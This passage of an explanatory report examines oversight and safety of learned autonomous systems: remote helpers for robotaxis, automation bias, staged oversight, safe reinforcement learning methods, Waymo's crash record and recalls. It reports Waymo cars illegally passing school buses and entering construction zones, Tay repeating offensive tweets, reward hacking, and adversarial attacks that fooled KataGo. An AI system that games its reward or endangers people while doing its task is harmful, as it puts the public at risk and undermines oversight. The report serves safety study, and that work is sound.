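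In the report's most troubling case, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Human assistance can therefore introduce mistakes that the software may not catch. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate.

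Some companies described how they cope when staff are overloaded. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and offers fewer robotaxis when they are very busy. Aurora says its driverless trucks will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if a request goes unanswered. Waymo bases its staffing on past requests by city and time of day and says it can bring in more assistants when demand rises, but these measures were not enough on 20 December.

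### How well do people supervise automation?

People tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, so having enough staff doesn't guarantee good supervision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave students simulated flying tasks that included watching gauges for certain events. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to most of these events, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. Students with the aid also often followed its advice when it was wrong, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

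The participants were students in a laboratory, so the exact percentages may not apply to trained staff. However, the same research group found similar errors among professional pilots. Remote assistants avoid part of the problem because they don't have to watch a screen for a rare failure. But someone who confirms hundreds of requests, nearly all of them safe, may be tempted to approve the next one without looking carefully.

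Ben Green applied this kind of evidence to 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials be able to override the computer, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that all of these policies assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Officials often follow bad recommendations, and when they override the algorithm, they often make the decision worse. The policies may do harm because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and lets the agency and the seller blame an official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review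 that justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

Green was writing about government decisions, such as those based on risk scores, where an official usually has time to consider each case. Overseeing a fast system should be even harder. People can catch errors when they have the time, the information and a reason to look, so the critique doesn't show that human oversight is useless. But it does show why a legal duty of oversight needs a test of performance. Otherwise, a company can comply by employing someone who has no realistic chance of catching a mistake. For robotaxis, the test could be a drill like the mock disasters Koopman has suggested holding at Waymo's test sites, with city officials taking part.

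### Loosening oversight in stages

Another approach is to begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, for example, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne medication from a short list of topical treatments. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

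The scheme gives the closest attention to the stages where the least is known about the system. If 3% of prescriptions are wrong, there is about a 95% chance that the first 100 will include at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But if one prescription in a thousand causes serious harm, there is about a 61% chance that the first 500 patients will include no such case (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Basing the stages on patient numbers therefore works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. This matters less for acne creams than it would for stronger drugs.

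The calculation assumes that the reviewing doctor notices every error, but the experiments on automation give reason to doubt this. It also assumes that the system stays the same. After a software update, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies, so a careful scheme would bring back closer checks for each major version. A system that learned continually would never build up a long record under one fixed policy.

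Two experts, Koopman and Cummings, argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that robotaxi operators should have to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. This is compatible with Utah's approach, because a long record is a reason to trust a system's individual decisions, but a larger fleet does more damage when all its cars fail together. A company could reasonably face fewer checks on each car and stricter requirements for the fleet.

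### Which forms survive at scale?

People cannot approve each action when a system takes many actions quickly. They can still approve decisions that are rare and affect many cars, such as whether to release a new software version or suspend service in a city. Waymo made such a decision when it suspended service at 5:55 pm, almost an hour after the backlog began. Suspending service earlier would probably have helped more than answering individual requests a little faster.

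People can also monitor a fleet better as a whole than car by car. One person cannot follow 43 cars, but can follow the length of the queue and the number of stopped cars. Waymo's new alert and Zoox's monitoring of its staff both work at the fleet level. Neither requires someone to stay attentive through months of normal operation, but the alarm has to work and someone needs the authority to act on it.

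Reviewing a system's actions afterwards scales well, because a sample of the records can reveal a pattern. But it comes too late for a patient waiting for an ambulance, and it helps only those who can see the records. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had refused to disclose how many times its cars had stalled. The company later released the total, but the city still cannot see how long each stop lasted or where it happened. City planners would need both details to work out which streets are likely to jam in the next emergency.

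Limits set in advance scale best because they need no human attention for each decision. Runtime checks can enforce some of them by blocking unsafe actions before the system carries them out. Whittlestone and colleagues asked whether a threshold that shuts a system down and alerts a person would count as enough oversight. The answer depends largely on whether shutting down is safe. An office's heating can usually go off for an hour without hurting anyone, but a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes a hazard, and hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's emergency routes. Smith has spent four years pressing for the industry's engineering definitions to include a minimum standard for a safe stop.

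Weapons raise the same issue with higher stakes. A US Department of Defense directive, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Exercising that judgement need not mean approving each shot. A defence against incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, so a commander has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where to switch the system on and what it may fire at. The International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for binding limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of such weapons' use, and for a ban on those that target people. Deciding in advance is easier to defend for a ship facing missiles on the open sea than for a weapon in a town, where civilians may arrive after the commander has decided.

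San Francisco wants the state to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans that expand as their fleets and service areas grow. Companies would have to consult the city on these plans and test them in joint exercises, on the road if necessary. The city's supervisors questioned Waymo in March 2026. KQED reported that, starting that July, state law would require companies to connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds.

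## How is a system that learns by trial and error made safe before release?

Human approval of a new policy means little unless developers can first make the policy safe and can tell whether it is. Trial and error makes both difficult, because a simple learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that developers cannot let a car run over pedestrians, or an energy controller cut off a hospital's electricity, to teach the system to avoid those actions. Purely digital systems have the same problem. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which adapted to feedback from the public, reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down.

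Researchers call the search for a way around this *safe exploration*. Their methods replace some of the trial and error with existing knowledge, such as a model of the machine or old records, so any guarantee depends on whether that knowledge is correct.

### Putting a limit on harm

Designers often discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The delivery robot described earlier took the short route, with its dangerous crossing, unless the crash penalty was above about 17. That number means nothing to the people at the crossing. *Constrained learning* lets designers limit the harm itself. They give each step a cost cₜ, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and keep it separate from the reward rₜ. Training then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

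maximise E[Σ γᵗ × rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ × cₜ] ≤ d

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes the separation as a protection against reward hacking, since a high reward can no longer make up for too much harm.

Suppose the robot's designers allow 5 crashes per 100 trips, without discounting the crashes. Always taking the short route causes about 10 crashes per 100 trips, which breaks the limit, and always taking the safe route gives up some reward. The best policy within the limit picks the short route at random on half of the trips, which causes about 5 crashes per 100 trips. A limit of 5% is easier to debate in public than a penalty of 17, but maximising the reward tends to use up the whole allowance.

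A limit on the average also permits single disasters. Imagine two policies that each make a thousand trips. The steady policy does 1 unit of damage on every trip. The erratic policy does no damage on 999 trips and 1,000 units on the other one. Different kinds of limit treat them differently:

| Limit | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage of at most 1 | Passes | Passes |
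| At most a 1% chance of damage above 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Average of at most 10 over the worst 1% of trips | Passes (average 1) | Fails (average 100) |
| Never more than 10 on any trip | Passes | Fails |

The limit on the worst 1% of trips is stricter than the limit on probability, since any policy that meets the first also meets the second at the same threshold (*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2026). In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the best policy under an absolute limit did exactly 5 units of damage in every run, while the damage under an average limit varied widely between runs.

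For accidents so serious that even one is too many, *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019) suggests limiting the probability that any accident happens at all. However, if every trip carries the same small chance of an accident, at least one accident becomes almost certain over enough trips. If the chance is one in a million per trip, a fleet that makes a million trips has about a 63% chance of at least one accident. The fleet's overall risk therefore depends on the number of trips as well as the limit per trip.

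### Checking every action

*Runtime checks* are separate from the policy, so they can block or replace unsafe actions during training as well as after release. During training, the agent can explore while the check stops the worst actions. In simple cases, engineers remove certain actions from the list of options. More often, the danger of an action depends on the situation, so the check has to calculate whether it is safe.

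One common tool is the *barrier function*. Engineers choose a safety measure h(x), where x is the current state. The measure is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a warehouse robot, h might be the distance to the nearest person minus one metre. It isn't enough to check that h is above zero now, because a fast robot may be too close to stop. The check therefore limits how much h can fall in one step:

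h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

The engineers set η between 0 and 1. When a robot is 6 metres from a person, h is 5. If η is 0.2, the next step must leave h at 4 or more. If the policy proposes a speed that would reduce h to 3, the check substitutes the nearest speed that keeps it at 4. If h falls to the minimum each time, the next two minimums are 3.2 and 2.56. The robot can keep approaching more and more slowly, but h never drops below zero.

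This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average because it covers every step, but it also relies on more assumptions. The engineers need to predict the next state, and a person who walks towards the robot can make that prediction wrong. The sensors have to measure the distance correctly, and at least one available action has to satisfy the condition.

Sometimes no action can both accomplish the task and keep the system within its safety limits. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, use the example of a cart that balances a pole while staying on a short track. If the pole tips outwards near the end of the track, the cart would have to leave the track to catch it. They list such conflicts, and deadlock, among the open problems. They consider systems with many variables or incomplete observations the main obstacle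 to wider use, and a car in a city has to deal with both.

### The checks on Google's cooling and Waymo's cars

Google's cooling system uses several simple checks, which Gamble and Gao describe as follows:

1. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and discards those with low confidence.
2. It tests the best action against a list of safety limits that the data centre's operators have set.
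3. It sends the action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system tests it again against its own limits.
4. Monitoring continues after the action. If the system breaks a limit, it switches automatically to a neutral state, and the changeover is gradual to avoid a sudden jolt to the equipment.

If operators take back control, the system returns to the rules the industry used before. Google also limited the system to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but the system's past record would be weaker evidence in the new conditions.

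The local check is the best part of this design because it doesn't rely on the neural network's predictions. An error in the network can still waste energy, but the check compares the network's actions with limits that people wrote separately. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the checks rejected an action, so it is unclear how much of the system's safety comes from what it learned and how much from the checks.

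Each Waymo car has a separate validation layer that verifies the paths the Driver proposes. The base model helps by producing a structured description of the scene, including objects and road layout, alongside its less readable internal numbers. A conventional program can test a path against a list of objects much more easily than against those numbers.

The shared base model may be a weakness here too, because it generates the paths and, according to Waymo, also supplies signals for validating them. If the model fails to detect a cyclist, the Driver could plan a path through the cyclist and the validation layer could miss the error. Waymo may also feed the layer independent sensor data, but it doesn't mention any in its description. Based on the published evidence, the layer should catch bad plans more reliably than perception errors.

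Rejecting an action and shutting down are both easier in a data centre than in a moving car. If an action is rejected, the cooling can keep its previous settings, whereas the car needs another path almost immediately.

### Learning from records and simulators

*Offline learning*, which means training on records of past operation, avoids harmful exploration because the agent takes no actions during training.

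Developers can also use the records to estimate how a new policy would perform, by giving more weight to actions it would choose more often than the operators did. Gilbert and colleagues describe this reweighting as a basic part of the method. Suppose operators opened a certain valve in 5% of similar situations, and the new policy would open it in 50%. Each recorded opening then counts ten times. If the operators opened the valve only twice, the estimate is based on just two events. If they never opened it, developers cannot tell from the records what would happen.

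A neural network will predict the effect of opening a valve even if the valve was never opened in the recorded data, and the prediction may be far too optimistic. A common remedy is to penalise the policy during training for moving outside the recorded data. This makes the policy cautious, but it also rules out improvements that nobody has tried. Even then, the policy may cause harm when it is used, because offline learning only guarantees that the training is harmless.

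The agent can try the valve in a simulator, and developers can randomise the conditions to allow for errors in the simulator. Waymo uses text prompts to change the weather or the time of day in recorded street scenes.

Randomisation alone still optimises average performance over the simulated conditions. If developers know how far the simulator might be from reality, they can get a firmer guarantee by requiring the policy to stay within its safety limit for every possible system inside that margin. The guarantee does not cover conditions outside the margin, such as ice when the policy was trained only on roads ranging from wet to dry.

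### Learning safely after a cautious start

Wendl and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a method called SOOPER, which lets an agent learn in the real world. It starts with a cautious policy, which developers can get from records or a simulator. This policy may be slow or inefficient, but it must be safe. A more ambitious policy then does the exploring under supervision:

1. The software keeps a running total of the cost so far in the current attempt.
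2. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took that action and the cautious policy then took over.
3. If the total would stay below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.
4. The software uses the results to improve its model of the world, which makes later estimates less pessimistic.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used 6. An action estimated to use 3 more can go ahead, but one estimated to use 5 more triggers the cautious policy. Between attempts, the ambitious policy trains in the learned model. Each simulated run ends where the cautious policy would take over, so the agent learns to avoid that point whenever it can earn more reward safely.

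Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every attempt, including the earliest. This improves on methods that are safe only once training has finished. The proof assumes that the system changes smoothly, that its random disturbances follow a known pattern and that the software's estimates of its own uncertainty are correct. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, an individual attempt can still exceed it. Someone must also provide a safe policy at the outset, which is the hardest part in a setting like city driving.

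### What superhuman Go programs missed

Most of these methods aim for good results under expected conditions. Go is an unusually clear test of how much this helps, because its rules never change and the best programs play far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking program had access to the KataGo network's output for any position but not to its parameters, and it could only make legal moves in the games.

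The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, so this simple runtime check stopped the attack it was written to prevent.

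The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

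KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before it lost the ring. Discarding low-confidence actions, as Google's cooling system does, would probably not have prevented the mistake.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others: nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender, and a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives results from both papers and from *Beyond the Board*, the later team's summary. The search column shows roughly how many positions the defending program examined per move.

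| Defending program | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring attacks, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring attacks, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
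| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Searching more positions helped, but searching 10 million took over an hour per move. All the attacks in the table used some version of the ring. Human players find the versions much alike and equally easy to stop, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one version to the next.

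The defences easily stopped attacks that the defending program had already faced, and they made new attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but it did not in their tests, even though Go suits the defender unusually well.

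How much this matters in other systems depends on whether anyone is trying to exploit the weakness. A similar blind spot in a cooling system might never cause trouble, because the weather does not adapt to exploit it. Where a deliberate attack is plausible, blind spots become a security problem. Whittlestone and colleagues warned that an attacker could cause a robot that had seemed safe to collide with things by altering its sensor readings or corrupting its reward function. Attacks are also harder to detect while a system is exploring, because its data are already changing.

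Keeping a system secret from attackers gives only partial protection. The ring attacker trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An attacker could also take away some of a system's options, for example by jamming a valve. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this in small games, mostly versions of poker. Removing carefully chosen moves had 2.2 times the effect of removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in a game with 5,531. Further training did not help the players recover. These games are tiny, so the effect may not keep growing in larger systems.

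### Does private simulation hide the warning signs?

Whittlestone and colleagues warned in 2021 that private simulation could leave the public with fewer warning signs, and this has partly come true for robotaxis. Outsiders cannot see the collisions in Waymo's simulator. But Waymo says simulation cannot fully reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive alone. As long as that is true, new versions will keep showing some of their weaknesses on public streets. The San Francisco power cut publicly exposed one such weakness when hundreds of cars were already in service.

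The concern would be more serious if a company's simulator were, or seemed, good enough to let it skip most real-world trials. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the company's tests. As Whittlestone and colleagues observed, they might need to reproduce the training environment as well as the network, and small changes to either can alter the system's behaviour.

Simulation moves much of the evidence about a system's safety from public streets to the company's servers. Real crashes would be a terrible way to inform the public, so the sensible response is to make more of the simulation evidence available. Developers could publish the range of conditions they simulated and the failures they found, along with the final success rate.

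### Do safety checklists help?

General checklists for AI safety rarely cover problems specific to reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that does, called SAFE-RL. It has 17 questions about readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. Developers have to support each answer with evidence, because the researchers wanted to avoid safety documents that merely confirm what a team already believes.

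Three specialists tried the questions on their own projects, which covered keeping drones apart, drone routes and battery use, and small ground vehicles. One question was whether the system could detect situations unlike those in its training. The specialist on drone separation had a specific method, which measured how far new sensor readings were from the training data. The specialist on drone routes admitted to having no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have some kind of fault detector. Another question was what the system shows its human overseer. The specialist on ground vehicles answered "not applicable", because only the people training the vehicles oversaw them in use.

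The questions therefore revealed real gaps, which is useful at the design stage. But the trial was very small, two of the three specialists were co-authors, and all three assessed their own work. Some answers described a system's expected rather than observed behavior. The trial also did not measure whether using the checklist made any of the systems safer. A regulator could use such a list to decide what to examine, but a completed checklist is weak evidence that a system is safe.

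### What testing before release can show

If a robot completes n independent runs without a collision, its developers can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about 3/n. A thousand collision-free runs therefore suggest a rate below 0.3%, while showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million. Developers may be able to complete that many runs quickly in a simulator, but the result then applies only to the simulated world.

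The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In one set of 50 games, KataGo's improved version never lost to the original ring attacker, which suggests a loss rate below about 6% against that attacker. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network, even though KataGo was searching much further ahead than before.

Tests are much better at revealing faults than at proving that a system has none. They can also show that a new version handles the cases its predecessor got wrong, and that a runtime check blocks the actions on its list. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there were no adequate methods for verifying safety, even for policies that had stopped learning. Newer proofs help where engineers can describe the system accurately, but engineers still cannot do this for a city street.

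Developers can learn more from the same number of tests by searching for failures than by sampling ordinary conditions. People had played against the Go program KataGo and studied with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses. A program trained to beat KataGo found one of them, the passing trick, with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

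## What does the record of robotaxis show about reliability?

Tests before release cannot fully establish how reliable a robotaxi is, so its record on real streets matters. Waymo has the best-documented record of any system trained partly with reinforcement learning that the public uses every day. The company must report its crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and explain its recalls.

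No public source so far attributes any of the failures below to reinforcement learning, and the recall filings don't mention training methods. Waymo's Driver also learns from examples of good driving and works alongside conventional software and human assistants. A fault could come from any of these. The record is therefore evidence about large learned driving systems in general, but only weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

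### The crash record

Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
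| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row compares about three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. A count that small could be partly due to luck, but the top of the usual 95% range for a count of three is just under nine, still about 85% fewer than 58.

The human figures come from police records and estimates of total mileage in the same counties. Waymo adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters a lot, because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

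Waymo also raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%. The other two rows use no such correction and show reductions at least as large, so the finding of a large reduction doesn't depend on it.

The choice of comparison is more debatable, because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The record shows that the cars do better than the current mix of drivers, which is easier than doing better than careful drivers.

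Waymo's own researchers wrote the main papers behind the method. The papers were peer reviewed, and the company publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two independent analyses, by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, that support the safety claim. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* used federal data to show that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The federal data are based on Waymo's own crash reports, so they are more useful for checking the company's calculations than for checking whether it reports crashes accurately.

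Insurance claims provide a more independent check. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% when compared with people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

Tesla and Zoox also claim to be safer than human drivers. To test those claims in the same way, an outsider would need each company's crashes and its driverless mileage by city and type of road. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not detailed mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. According to the Los Angeles Times, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but opening an investigation doesn't establish how often the cars crash. Small fleets also drive too few miles to support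 precise estimates. An operator with a million miles and no injury crashes could show only that its rate is probably below 3 per million miles, not far under the human rate of 3.77.

### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

Waymo reports deaths only in a combined count with serious injuries, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

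The required distance follows from the same rule as the robot's collision-free runs in the previous section. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A common benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2013. The distance needed to show a lower rate with 95% confidence is therefore:

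n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

At its recent pace, Waymo would have passed that total in July 2026, but that distance is enough only if no one has died in any crash that counts. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

A safe fleet could easily fail this test, so failing it would not show that the cars were more dangerous than people. If the cars were twice as safe as the benchmark, they would still be involved in 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and the chance of no deaths would be only about 22%.

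The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a single fleet. It counts a death in a two-car crash once, against the miles driven by both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo, a simple count of the fleet's fatal crashes puts the whole death against Waymo's miles alone, which makes the fleet look worse. The national rate also includes motorways and rural roads, where Waymo has driven much less or not at all.

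The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same driver under similar conditions, and that crashes are independent of each other. Waymo's recalls cast doubt on all three assumptions.

### School buses

Drivers throughout the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta documented another six. In one of the Austin cases, the car moved off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

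Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the way because the software determined that the car was holding up the bus.

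Waymo's feature for giving way to buses did not cause this behaviour until the company changed its prediction method. The feature then led cars to pass buses while children were getting on or off.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations caused by the fault, but no collisions. It had installed a fix in every affected car by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

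NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a further violation in Austin on 12 January, which involved the kind of remote-assistance mistake Markey's office also reported. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but it then drove past the extended stop arms after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to the car's query about whether this was a school bus with active signals.

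This fault seems different from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly and waited until a person gave it the wrong answer, which new software priorities would not necessarily have prevented. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo, so human drivers do not set a high standard here.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will examine why and has not reached a finding. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

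The finding that most of the counted incidents came after the fix may sound worse than it is. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before every car had the fix, while the period afterwards included much of a school year. If there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 27 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have halved. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because the total number of incidents isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

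Waymo's reply is hard to assess for a similar reason. A citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. It's good news if the citations have really stopped, but a much better measure would be a count of how often the cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they pass it.

### Motorway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless motorway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving while it improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them.

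On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo took its cars off motorways the next day. A passenger told CBS News that in one incident that month the car had sped up despite the signs, the lights and the police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which could occur together: the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. A software update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down when it detected it might be in a construction zone. It also gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered one. Motorway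 driving resumed from 25 June.

In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's motorways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work. The bar will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

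Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless motorway trips in its other markets but kept serving ordinary streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second halt to motorway rides in California that year.

The school-bus recall concerns a fault that appeared with a single release, but the construction recall covers software going back to March 2022. That weakness may have existed for years before Waymo's motorway service exposed it. If so, Waymo's good record over tens of millions of miles on city streets showed little sign of it.

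A third recall, in May 2026, concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a higher-speed road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

### Why the averages missed these failures

The school-bus violations and motorway incursions barely affect Waymo's safety comparison. The comparison counts crashes, and Waymo reported none from the school-bus fault or the November incidents on Route 101. It also leaves out motorways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a fair comparison.

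Even a crash comparison that included every road could miss a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 67 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Suppose also that 10,000 of those miles are near motorway roadworks, where the cars are a hundred times as dangerous as elsewhere. The extra danger would add less than one crash to the total. No one could detect that in the average, even though the cars would pose a serious risk to construction workers.

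A better measure would be the number of failures per encounter. If a fleet met 3,000 stopped school buses and passed none illegally, its operator could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in a thousand. A large fleet might collect that evidence within weeks, whereas comparing deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Waymo's cars record what they meet, so the company could probably produce such figures for school buses, roadworks and flooded roads. A regulator could then judge much more reliably whether a fix had worked.

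### Does the record carry over to new software?

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that separating them by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study emergency braking. Combining the miles is reasonable as long as the releases behave alike.

Waymo has no practical way to demonstrate the fatality rate of each software version separately. In the first half of 2026 its fleet drove about four million miles a week, so a version would have to stay in service for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles. Waymo replaces its software much more often than that. For example, it replaced the release with the school-bus fault after eleven weeks.

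The long record is still useful evidence, though more about the company than about the version in the car today. It shows that Waymo's way of building and testing software has usually produced safe versions. But the August 2025 release came from the same process and had a new fault that put children at risk. Outsiders should therefore treat the miles driven by earlier releases as some evidence that a new one is safe, and as weaker evidence when Waymo has changed a major component or moved into a new setting.

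It is harder to judge how much credit a fix deserves when the driving policy is learned. The policy has no separate rule for school buses that an engineer could inspect, so the engineer has to retrain the network and test it. The tests show whether the car now handles the cases they include, but they don't establish whether it will handle a new arrangement of traffic cones. The Go program KataGo had a similar weakness, since training it against one version of the ring attack did not protect it from the next.

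The comparison with KataGo is only suggestive. Waymo has not explained how the November closure differed from those in the spring, or whether the June update failed or didn't cover it. Both recalls also involved a conflict between priorities, which engineers could easily get wrong in hand-written rules. The failures fit what one would expect of a learned driver, but they don't show that a conventional program would have done better.

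### One driver in thousands of cars

In both recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Every car had the same software, whereas a faulty batch of brakes may affect only some of the cars in a recall.

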